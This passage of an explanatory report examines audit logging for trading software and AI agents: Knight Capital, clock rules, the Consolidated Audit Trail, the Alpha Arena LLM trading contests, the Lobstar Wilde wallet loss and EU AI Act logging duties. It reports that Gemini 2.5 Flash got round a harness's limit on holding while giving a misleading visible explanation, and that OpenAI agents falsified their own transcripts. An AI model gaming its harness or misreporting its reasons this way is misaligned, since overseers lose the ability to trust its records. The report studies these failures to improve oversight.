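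An algorithm identifier shows a regulator which program the firm *believes* it used. If Knight had traded under these rules, it would presumably have put the same identifier on orders from all eight servers, because it thought they ran the same software. An identifier computed from the program's files, such as a hash, would have differed on the eighth server.

Firms in the EU also have to record material changes to their trading software, including who made and approved each change. These records help find a bad change, but Knight's problem was a server that had not been updated. A record of the installation would have helped only if it listed the result for each server.

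A trading agent based on a language model may also trade differently under the same identifier after someone edits its prompt or the provider updates the model. The firm would need to issue a new identifier for each such change, or record the prompt and model version separately.

### Clocks at 1,500 executions a second

Four million executions in 45 minutes is about 1,480 a second, or one every 0.68 milliseconds. At this pace, small differences between clocks can put events in the wrong order.

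Suppose an investigator wants to know whether another firm's trade was a reaction to one of Knight's. Knight's log puts its trade at 400.0 milliseconds past the second, and the other firm's log puts its trade at 400.6. If each clock may be wrong by up to 0.1 milliseconds, the real gap is between 0.4 and 0.8 milliseconds, so Knight traded first. If each clock may be wrong by up to a full millisecond, the other firm could have traded as much as 1.4 milliseconds before Knight, and the investigator can't tell from the logs which trade came first.

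The EU has recently updated its rules on this. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025) replaced the older clock standard on 2 March 2026. The version that the European Commission (2025) published in the EU's Official Journal sets these limits on the difference from UTC, the international reference time:

| Largest difference allowed | Who has to meet it | Executions in that time at Knight's average pace |
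| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | Traders who agree deals by voice or negotiation | 1,480 |
| 1 millisecond | Trading venues whose systems take more than 1 millisecond to respond | 1.5 |
| 100 microseconds (0.1 milliseconds) | High-frequency traders and faster venues | 0.15 |

In the US, the reporting rules for brokers allow most clocks a difference of 50 milliseconds, enough time for 74 of Knight's executions.

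High-frequency traders in the EU also have to record times in steps of 0.1 microseconds, a thousand times finer than the accuracy of the clock. The extra digits can put events from the same clock in order, though a sequence number would do this almost as well within one firm. The digits don't help much when an investigator compares records from two firms.

The table for traders lists high-frequency, voice, quote-based and negotiated trading, but has no row for a slower algorithm that trades on an ordinary exchange. An agent that needs several seconds for each decision might therefore not be covered, although a broker or exchange that handles its orders would still have to meet its own standard.

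Firms must also document the exact point in their systems where they apply a timestamp, keep that point the same, and review the arrangement every year. Designers of agent harnesses could adopt this rule with little effort. If a person approves an order after the model produces it, a timestamp from when the model produced the order can differ by seconds from one applied when the order leaves the firm's systems.

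FIA EPTA (2024), a group of European trading firms, supported most of the proposed clock rules and asked for one to be stricter. It wanted firms that trade directly with clients on fast systems to meet the same standard as equally fast exchanges, and the final regulation requires this.

### Controls, storage and the Consolidated Audit Trail in the US

In the US, different rules cover controls before a trade, storage of records, and reports to regulators.

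Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls designed to block orders that would exceed its credit or capital limits, that have an erroneous price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. The broker must also keep a written description of these controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

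Knight fell short on all of these points. Its written description was incomplete, and its chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. In October 2011 a trading desk had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could also send erroneous orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under this rule.

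Rule 17a-4 generally requires brokers to keep order records for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. Brokers can keep electronic records in storage that nobody can overwrite or, since 2023, keep an audit trail of every change and deletion from which they can recreate the original record. The rule doesn't require a hash chain or an anchor outside the firm, so regulators rely on the broker and its storage supplier to have set the system up properly.

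The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a central database of orders. The SEC ordered it to be created in 2012, after regulators struggled to explain the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. *The SEC Is Starting a Massive Database of Every Stock Trade* (Schulp, 2023) explains that the CAT is meant to contain every order, change, cancellation and execution in US-listed shares and options, on all markets. It has collected trading data since 2020.

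The CAT links reports from different firms so that regulators can follow an order from the customer to the exchange. With such a record of Knight's trading, a regulator could have seen that a few hundred customer orders had produced millions of executions. But brokers normally send their reports after the trading day, so regulators use the CAT to investigate trades that have already happened. Only the controls under Rule 15c3-5 can stop a bad order before it reaches the market.

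In November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to run the CAT database itself, taking over responsibility from the exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulator. Brokers would report substantially the same information as now. According to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the proposal would leave the existing clock and timestamp requirements in place and require firms to keep what they report for at least three years. The current rules apply until the SEC makes a final decision.

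### What an order record leaves out

Together, these rules require a record of what a trader ordered, when, at what price and on which market, and what happened to the order. The EU also requires the name of the person or the code of the algorithm responsible. None of these records has a field for the reason for the order.

This mattered little for Knight, because investigators could find the reasons in the program. They still needed evidence from outside the order records. Millions of accurate entries would have shown that SMARS was sending too many orders, but not that a flag had two meanings or that a technician had missed a server.

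An investigator would have to look for the reasons behind an order from a language-model trading agent in the agent's transcript. A firm could put the transcript's identifier in the order record, so that regulators still receive a short, standard entry and can ask the firm for the full transcript.

Even required fields can be wrong when a program fills them in. US rules require a broker selling shares it doesn't own to mark the order as a short sale. Many of Knight's orders on 1 August were short sales, but SMARS marked them as ordinary sales. A regulator who trusted that field would have misunderstood the trades, but comparing it with Knight's holdings would have exposed the error.

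### Objections to the CAT

The CAT has cost far more to run than the SEC expected. Mondaq's *The CAT’s Ninth Life* reports that the SEC estimated annual operating costs of $55.8 million in 2016, while the figure for 2025 was over $248 million, mainly because trading volumes and the number of messages had grown. In July 2025 a federal court struck down the plan for sharing these costs after the trading firm Citadel Securities and a trade group challenged it, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025).

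SIFMA, a trade group for securities firms, supports the CAT's purpose but considers it too large and its deadlines too strict. SIFMA's *The CAT's Out of Sync* argues that regulators could allow 9 to 24 more hours for submitting and correcting data without losing anything they need. The argument is reasonable because nobody uses the CAT to stop orders in real time.

The SEC has accepted much of this criticism. In March 2026 it approved longer processing deadlines, a cap on spending and the deletion of data older than three years. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) reports that the SEC estimates the savings at $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. With earlier cuts, the 2026 budget came to about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate. The SEC now intends to pay its costs of running the CAT with money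 from Congress. This would end the dispute over how exchanges and brokers share the bill without reducing the database's total cost.

The other main objection is that the data could be stolen. In 2019 SIFMA warned that up to 3,000 people at 24 organisations would be able to download it in bulk. SIFMA wanted all analysis done inside one closely controlled system. Schulp points out that hackers had broken into the SEC in 2016, and that the SEC proposed stronger security rules for the CAT in 2020 but never finished them. She also objects on principle to a government database of what individuals buy and sell.

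The SEC responded mainly by collecting less data. Firms no longer report customers' names, addresses, years of birth or tax numbers to the CAT, as PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy* (2026) explains. This greatly reduces the harm a break-in could do to ordinary investors, but investigators have to get a customer's identity from somewhere else. It protects large funds less, because a thief could profit from their trading patterns without knowing any names. The November 2026 proposal would limit the use of CAT data to authorised staff with a regulatory purpose, which addresses misuse more than theft.

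Few of the organisations involved now want to abolish the CAT. Corso (2026) reports in *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* that the exchanges told the SEC there is "no realistic fallback". CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* reports that the CAT was used in prosecuting an alleged $47 million scheme to trade ahead of other people's orders. Such cases depend on comparing the times of different traders' orders, which a single broker's log doesn't allow.

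## Language models that trade: Alpha Arena and Lobstar Wilde

Investigators could find the reason for Knight's unwanted orders in the code of SMARS, but a trading agent based on a language model has no such code. Its strategy consists of English instructions and the model's interpretation of them, and it can react to a news story or a stranger's message as well as to prices. Like any agent, it may also choose differently when given the same instructions and prices again, so an investigator needs the output from the original run.

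A language model can take a position into account only if that position appears in its context, whereas a conventional trading program looks up its positions in a database. In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger tokens worth several hundred thousand dollars, apparently because its context no longer included the fact that it owned them. The agents in Alpha Arena, a series of public trading contests, received their current positions before every decision.

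### Alpha Arena's first season

In the autumn of 2025 the startup Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each and let them trade without human intervention until 3 November. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts follow the price of an asset and never expire. The models could bet on rising or falling prices and use leverage, which means taking a position much larger than the money behind it. They traded on Hyperliquid, a decentralised exchange where outsiders can check that a trade took place.

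Every two to three minutes, the harness sent each model the same instructions, recent prices with some indicators calculated from them, and the state of the model's own account. It sent no news and no history of earlier decisions. The model returned an order or a decision to hold, along with a short justification, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an exit plan. The plan set a price for taking profits, a price for cutting losses and a condition that would void it.

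Nof1 published long extracts from the record of one trade. On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 with 20-fold leverage, so it put up about $3,350 for about $67,000 of bitcoin. It planned to sell at $111,000, or at $106,361 if the price fell. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the harness called the model 443 times, and each time the model kept the position. The price then reached $111,000 and the position closed automatically, for a profit of about $1,840 before fees.

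The exchange would have recorded a purchase and a sale for this trade. The 443 decisions to hold exist only in Nof1's records, because a model that holds sends no order. The justification field is empty for the last of these decisions, so a reader has to look for the reason in the longer reasoning text.

The account data that the harness sent to the model included the exchange's order numbers, so a reader can match Nof1's records to Hyperliquid's. For another of Claude's positions, in the cryptocurrency XRP, the fields for the two exit orders contained −1 instead of an order number. This probably means that no exit orders were waiting on the exchange and that the exit plan existed only in the text the harness kept sending back to the model. If so, a fault in the harness could have removed the plan while the position stayed open.

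Most of the models lost heavily, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*:

| Model | Final balance | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together, the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300. These balances come from Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, but ForkLog notes that the contest's own website showed lower balances. The exchange's records could show which were right.

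### Season 1.5 and what outsiders could check

The next contest, Season 1.5, started in late November 2025 and used US technology stocks. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments* lists the eight models as Grok 4.20, Grok 4, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Max. Each model had $10,000 in each of four competitions, which ran for two weeks with different prompts. One prompt showed the models how their rivals were doing, and another encouraged high leverage.

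The models lost about a third of the money and made a profit in only 6 of 32 results, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. Grok 4.20 made money in all four competitions and gained 12% on average, according to Azhang's announcement, reproduced in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. The other seven models therefore made a profit in only 2 of their 28 results.

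Nof1 then began preparing a second season in which models could search the web and take several steps before trading. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (late November 2026) still refers to two seasons, so the new one may not have taken place.

Azhang also wrote that "all trades & model outputs are 100% verifiable". In the first season this was true only of the trades. Blockworks' *AI trades on Hyperliquid* reported that Qwen had a single open bet on the cryptocurrency ether, worth $42,720, and would close it if the price ended a four-hour period below $3,900. Anyone could check the position on the exchange. The exit condition came from Nof1's website, and readers had to trust that Nof1 had published the model's output unchanged. Nothing suggests that Nof1 changed it, but publicly posting a hash of each output when the model placed the order would have made later changes detectable.

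Nof1 also kept the system prompt secret. Readers could see the prices the models received but not all of the instructions, which matters because small changes in wording affected the trades. In early tests the price series ran from newest to oldest, and several models read it as oldest to newest even though a note explained the order. An investigator who had the right prices but not the exact layout of the prompt would not have known why the models misread them.

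### Luck and skill over two weeks

Nof1 warns against picking the best model from one run. Claude's account, for example, was up 23% on 20 October and had lost 42% two weeks later.

Over two weeks, even a skilled trader's results are mostly luck. A fund has a good record if its average yearly return is as large as the typical yearly fluctuation around it. Over two weeks, that fund's average return is 26 times smaller, but the typical fluctuation is only about five times smaller (√26 ≈ 5.1). If returns follow a bell curve and each period is independent of the last, the fund will lose money in about 42% of two-week periods. Leverage makes the gains and losses larger but doesn't make them better evidence of skill.

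Grok 4.20's four profits are better evidence of skill than a single win, but how much better depends on how independent the competitions were. About 19% of all results were profitable. If the competitions were independent, the chance that at least one of eight equally skilled models would profit in all four would be about 1%. But they seem to have covered the same two weeks, with the same kind of stocks. If one lucky choice of stocks had decided all four results, the chance would be about 81%. The actual chance is somewhere in between, and repeating the contest in other months would narrow the range.

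Winners are also easy to find when there are many contests. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests, according to Business Standard. Each had at least one model that made money, but the median model made a profit in only two.

The records are much better evidence of how the models behave, because each run contains hundreds of decisions. Under the same prompt in Season 1.5, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. Some habits lasted across seasons, although the markets were different. Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini was willing to bet on falling ones, and Qwen took large risks. A firm that replaces one model with another should therefore expect its trading to change, even if it keeps the same instructions.

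### Lobstar Wilde

Nik Pash, a software developer, ran Lobstar Wilde on the open-source agent OpenClaw. He wrote about it under the name pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. He gave Lobstar Wilde a crypto wallet containing $50,000, an X account and access to trading services. Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR in the agent's honour and sent about 5% of the supply to its wallet. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and gave it to people who begged for money on X.

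One morning Pash found that the agent had stopped. A tool call in its session had a name longer than the 200 characters the model provider allowed, so the provider rejected every request that included the session's text. When a session gets too long, OpenClaw normally prompts the agent to save important facts to disk, then summarises the session. Both steps need a working call to the model, so neither could help. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations.

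The agent resumed its habit but did not recover the information that it already owned a large number of tokens. When a stranger asked for 4 SOL (about $320) to treat an uncle's tetanus, it bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR and then checked its balance. According to Pash, it mistook the whole balance of 52 million tokens for the amount it had just bought and sent everything.

The old transcript had survived as a file, and the agent read at least part of it. If the agent had ever checked its balance, the file probably included the result. So "loss of session state" means that the holding was no longer in the text the model was working from, though a record of it may still have been on the disk. A balance in a transcript may be out of date, so it is better to check the wallet, which always has the current one.

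Reports differ on what Pash asked the agent to do. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) describes its goal as turning $50,000 into $1 million, while Pash writes that he told it to be itself and have fun. The instruction files would settle this, as with PocketOS.

### What the public ledger settled

Cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a ledger called a blockchain, with the sender's and recipient's addresses, the token, the amount and the time. Many independent computers hold copies, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. The blockchain is a target-side log that anyone can read, and it showed that tokens had moved from the agent's wallet to the stranger's. ChainCatcher gives the number as 52,439,283.

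The ledger does not record the gift's value in dollars. ForkLog estimates it at about $250,000, Whale Alert at $441,788 and pashpashpash at roughly $450,000. All three figures are the number of tokens multiplied by a market price. This overstates what a seller could get, because a large sale of a token with a small market pushes the price down. According to Whale Alert, the recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000.

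The ledger doesn't record a reason either. Pash's explanation fits better than the decimal error some observers blamed. By his account and ForkLog's, the agent sent every LOBSTAR token it had, and a misplaced decimal point would match that exact balance only by coincidence. ChainCatcher reported that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent a thousand times as many, but the smaller figure looks as if somebody derived it from the amount sent. At Whale Alert's valuation, 4 SOL would have bought about 38,000 tokens.

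The ledger can help test this, since it shows whether the transfer emptied the wallet and how many tokens the agent had just bought. But it can't show what was in the model's context, and Pash published no transcript of the session. Like the record of a git push, the ledger entry doesn't show whether an agent or a person was responsible. The publicity increased trading in the token, which earned the wallet fees, and the wallet ended the day with over $300,000. Nothing published suggests that Pash made the transfer himself, but only the agent's own records could rule that out.

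### A balance check before signing

To send tokens, a program signs the transfer with the wallet's key, and once the network has accepted it, nobody can call it back. Any check has to come before the signature. The amounts below use Whale Alert's valuation of about 0.84 cents per token, so apart from the final balance they are estimates:

| Step | Tokens | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balance before the purchase | 52,403,700 | $441,500 |
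| Purchase | 35,600 | $300 |
| Balance after the purchase | 52,439,283 | $441,800 |
| Planned gift | 35,600 | $300 |
| Actual gift | 52,439,283 | $441,800 |

The agent read only the third line. The first would have exposed the mistake, because the harness could then have applied a simple rule:

tokens to send ≤ balance after the purchase − balance before it

The left side was about 52.4 million and the right side about 35,600, so the harness would have refused to sign. A log entry with the number of tokens received in the purchase would have worked just as well, and the agent could have read that number from the ledger. A cap of $1,000 per transfer would also have blocked this one while allowing all the agent's usual gifts.

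The harness or the wallet software should check the balances. Pash recommends checking them before and after every transaction, but he admits that he knew this and still overlooked it. An agent told to check may lose that instruction after a crash, as this one lost track of its holding.

### Brokers that let agents trade

FINRA, which regulates brokers, first addressed AI agents in its annual oversight report of December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The summary on Business Wire warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond what the user intended, and that multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that FINRA recommends brokers track what agents do and decide where a person has to oversee them. This advice is for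 brokers, so it wouldn't have applied to a developer with a crypto wallet.

Several brokers have since opened accounts to agents. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) mentions Coinbase, which started in June 2026, and the German broker Scalable Capital. In the US, Robinhood (2026) announced in May that customers could connect an outside agent, such as Claude, over MCP. The agent trades in a separate account that holds only what the customer puts into it. The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap.

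Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tool calls available to an outside agent. One simulates an order and returns warnings, and another places the order. All orders appear in the customer's account history, so there should be a good record of what the agent did.

Robinhood is less likely to have a record of what the customer asked for. It promises that its support staff can review "exactly what you asked the agent to do" and compare it with what the agent did, but the same announcement warns that Robinhood does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents. The conversation with an outside agent takes place on the AI provider's systems, and Robinhood's server would normally receive only the tool calls. Support staff therefore probably could not read the request unless the agent passed it on.

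The promise is plausible for Robinhood's own agents. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the company offered the agents to millions of users roughly four months later, with a choice of OpenAI or Anthropic models. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested an early version, states that Robinhood logs and keeps the prompts and the agent's output, memory and actions. The public terms may differ.

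Approvals also differ between Robinhood's own agents and outside ones. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says that customers of its own agents review each trade before it goes through, unless they switch this off. Finder reports that approvals for outside agents had not yet reached every customer. Under the test agreement, an automated task could run as often as once a minute without asking for approval, and pausing it would not cancel orders that Robinhood had already received.

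### Stated reasons as evidence for a trade

Nof1's harness prompted the models for a justification with every order, and designers of trading records can reasonably disagree about whether that field is worth keeping.

A stated reason often contains claims that an investigator can check. Claude justified its bitcoin purchase partly with an indicator at 62.5, and the prompt did contain 62.558. A smaller Qwen model bought at 4,463.70 and planned to sell at a gain of 0.5%, which it calculated as 4,477.47. The correct figure is about 4,486. The order alone would have looked like a plan for a smaller gain, but the stated reason shows that the model made an arithmetic mistake. Exit conditions are especially useful because the model states them before anyone knows the outcome. For example, Nof1 could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro abandoned its own exit plans more often than the other models did.

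One of Nof1's own tests provides the main argument against relying on these fields. The harness let Gemini 2.5 Flash hold no more than three times in a row and gave it a visible one-line field for its thoughts. The model's internal reasoning included a complaint that it couldn't hold a fourth time. It then output a change of plan, with a neutral explanation in the visible field, and went back to holding. An auditor who had only the visible field would have seen an ordinary change of plan. Nof1 noticed the workaround because it also had the internal reasoning, and even that may not match what drives a model's choice.

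A justification can also come too late to have caused the trade. Claude's published order lists the direction, leverage and quantity before the justification. If the model wrote them in that sequence, it had already set the terms of the trade when it started to explain it, although its longer reasoning came earlier. Nof1 also found that asking the models for justifications and exit plans made them trade better, so a firm that removed the justification field to save space might change how its model trades.

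The difference between a stated and a true reason matters most where the law depends on intent. Spoofing, for example, means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders. An agent's writing "reducing exposure" each time it cancels an order is weak evidence of innocence. The pattern of orders and cancellations, which the broker already has, is better evidence of intent. Robinhood's test agreement makes the tester responsible for such trading whether or not they intended it.

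An investigator can test a stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. For example, Claude wrote that the indicator at 62.5 showed "room to run". The investigator could run the original prompt 20 times, then 20 more with the indicator at 85. If the model buys about as often in both sets, the indicator probably had little to do with the purchase. The 40 calls cost little, but the investigator needs the complete prompt, the exact model version and its settings, and the provider must still offer that version. Alpha Arena's system prompt is secret, so outsiders can't run this test on its trades.

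## What the EU AI Act requires these agents to log

Companies chose to keep nearly all the records in these cases, apart from the order records that market rules require. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging only for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. An agent is not high-risk just because it acts on its own. In ordinary use, coding assistants, security scanners, trading bots and most DevOps agents probably fall outside the requirement.

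The Act divides duties between the provider, which puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. For Claude Code, Anthropic is the provider and a developer's employer is the deployer.

### Articles 12, 19 and 26

The current text of Article 12, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must include events that help people notice when the system may have become dangerous or changed substantially. It must also support the provider's monitoring after the system goes on sale and the deployer's monitoring during use.

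The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from cameras, and not for agents. Logs of biometric identification must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Surapani and colleagues warn that writers on agent security often cite Article 13 as the record-keeping rule. That article covers the instructions for use, which must explain, where relevant, how a deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

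Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 gives the deployer the same duty, and each has to keep only the logs under its own control. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Six months would have been enough for Anthropic's review in July 2026, which found break-ins up to 16 weeks old, but not for a breach discovered after 11 months. The provider has to keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator may be able to read how a system was designed long after its logs are gone.

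Banks, brokers and other financial institutions that already follow EU rules on internal governance must keep these logs as part of their records under financial law, so they don't need a second archive. Following the financial rules also counts as meeting most of the Act's requirements for a quality management system. All of this applies to a trading agent only if the agent is high-risk.

### The new dates

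These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The new dates apply even if the standards are late again.

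The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market on its compliance date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. This could cause disputes about agents, because a provider can replace the underlying model without changing anything the customer sees. Whether the Act requires an agent to keep a log could depend on whether a new model is a significant design change.

### Four kinds of agent and Annex III

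Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including critical infrastructure, employment, essential services and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive. A system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends, as stated in materials such as the instructions and advertising. A system intended for a listed use remains covered by Annex III even if a person must approve each action.

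| Agent | Closest entry | High-risk in ordinary use? | What could change this |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding assistant | None | No | The provider offers it for a listed use, such as evaluating staff |
| DevOps agent | Point 2, critical infrastructure | Usually not | It protects people or equipment at a critical company |
| Security scanner | Point 2, critical infrastructure | Probably not | It also has a safety function |
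| Trading bot | Point 5(b), credit scoring | No | It assesses a person's creditworthiness |

Annex III doesn't list writing software as a high-risk use, and a coding assistant doesn't become high-risk because of what its user builds with it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the duties for a high-risk product don't automatically apply to the tool that produced it. If a bank uses Codex to write a credit-scoring program, Article 12 will require logs for the program but not for Codex.

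An AI system that analyzes a coding assistant's records could still fall under Annex III. Point 4(b) covers AI systems for managing people at work, including systems that evaluate their performance. An AI tool that ranks developers using their Claude Code telemetry could therefore be high-risk, although Claude Code itself is not.

### When a DevOps agent is a safety component

Point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the European Commission's draft, this point applies only if an EU country has identified the company using the system as critical. Such companies can include cloud providers and data centres.

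The system must also directly protect the infrastructure against risks of physical harm to people or property. The draft gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, and excludes systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the result a "narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. Most of a DevOps agent's work, such as restarting a service or clearing a full disk, is closer to the excluded examples. An agent that shuts down overheating equipment to prevent a fire would probably count.

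On this reading, Kiro would not have counted as a safety component at AWS. Even if Kiro deleted the environment, the reported result was an interruption to a billing tool, with no physical damage. PocketOS's lost bookings were not physical damage either.

The amended Act may be broader than the draft. It excludes systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation, where safety is not involved, but it includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes these as separate routes, one based on a system's purpose and the other on the consequences of its failure.

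Suppose a DevOps agent maintains the cloud servers that hold a hospital's patient records. Its purpose isn't safety, but deleting the wrong server could delay treatment. The agent could count as high-risk because of the consequences of its failure, but it would not under the draft guidelines' approach to critical infrastructure, because it doesn't directly protect anything physical. The European Commission published the draft, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, in May 2026, before the amendment took effect, and accepted comments until 23 July. The final version could resolve this conflict.

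A company selling a DevOps agent may not know which of its customers are critical, because that status can be confidential. The draft suggests that providers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, or that critical customers can demand this in their contracts. Contracts may therefore lead to better logs for some agents before any court decides whether the law requires them.

### Scanners and the cybersecurity exclusion

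Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory text, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from the safety components in point 2. The European Commission's draft gives examples such as honeypots (decoy systems that attract attackers) and software that detects unauthorised access. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page adds network monitoring for an electricity grid. Neither mentions penetration testing, but that is also a cybersecurity purpose, so AWS Security Agent would probably fall outside point 2 even when its customer is a power company.

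The exclusion is less certain for a scanner that could accidentally cause physical harm. A test request can crash an old pump controller, and the amended Act includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. That rule is in a binding article, while a recital only helps to interpret the articles, so a company that offers scanners for water or power plants should not rely on the recital alone.

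The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. This exclusion may cover OpenAI's unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack. Even if the attack counted as real-world testing, Article 12 would apply only if the system was high-risk.

### Credit scoring and trading

Point 5 of Annex III covers public benefits, the creditworthiness of individuals, life and health insurance, and emergency calls. No entry in the annex covers trading shares, currencies or crypto tokens. The credit-scoring entry applies only to natural persons, so it doesn't cover an agent that assesses a company's finances before buying its bonds.

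If a broker's agent assesses a customer's creditworthiness before the broker lends them money to trade with, that function would probably be high-risk. The broker could not avoid this by dividing the work among several agents, because the European Commission would treat linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system. Someone who runs a trading agent for purely personal, non-professional purposes has no deployer duties.

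### What Article 12 leaves open

The Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, as the appliedAI Institute notes. Article 12 doesn't mention tool arguments, credentials or the person who approved an action. Suppose a recruitment agent, which would be high-risk under the employment entries, rejects job applicants by calling a tool. With OpenTelemetry's defaults, the log would contain something like this:

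```
execute_tool reject_application   0.4 s   success
```

The agent has recorded an event automatically, which may satisfy the opening sentence of Article 12. But if the agent was rejecting everyone over 50, nobody could discover it from 300 such entries, and the log is supposed to help people identify this kind of risk. A regulator could reasonably find the log inadequate, although the provider could reply that the Act doesn't require the arguments to be logged.

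*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can meet the literal terms of the recording duty and still fail to support the human oversight that Article 14 requires. This seems right for the recruitment agent, because a supervisor who can't tell which applicant an entry concerns has no good way to decide whether to reverse the rejection.

The logging articles don't require logs to be tamper-evident. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. That requirement might extend to logs, but it doesn't clearly cover an agent that falsifies its own transcript, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

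Another gap arises when several agents contribute to one decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that no single log then captures the whole decision. Surapani and colleagues add that existing audit rules assume one application and one transaction. Under Articles 19 and 26, each company keeps the logs it controls, but neither article requires the companies to use a common trace identifier. An investigator might therefore be unable to join their records even if every company complied.

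The Act also fits agents on personal computers poorly. *Right to History* (2026) argues that Article 12 assumes a central provider that controls the log. When a transcript exists only on the user's laptop, the provider has little to keep, so whoever runs the agent has to preserve the record.

Voluntary guidance is more specific than the Act. *Agentic process evidence* quotes a security standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Under this standard, the record of a security-critical action that a system takes on its own initiative should include the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome. Records with these fields would have answered several of the open questions about PocketOS and Kiro.

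### Two unfinished standards

Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard officially linked to the Act, can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The standard intended for logging is prEN 18229-1, which Europe's standards bodies circulated for comment in May 2026 as CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

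The German engineering association VDE reports that the draft standard covers how to use risk management to choose which events to log, which events a deployer needs for monitoring, and what the instructions must contain. The draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as its users or environment. If the final standard leaves the choice of events to each provider's risk analysis, providers of similar agents could still keep quite different logs.

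For help with the technical details, the draft refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which describes common logging capabilities and an information model (a shared structure for the entries). In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage but that neither standard was finished. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft.

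iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version. That would leave companies less than six months before the first high-risk duties apply. It also lists security among the draft's aims, so the standard might address the integrity of logs, which Article 12 does not.

### Should the duty be wider?

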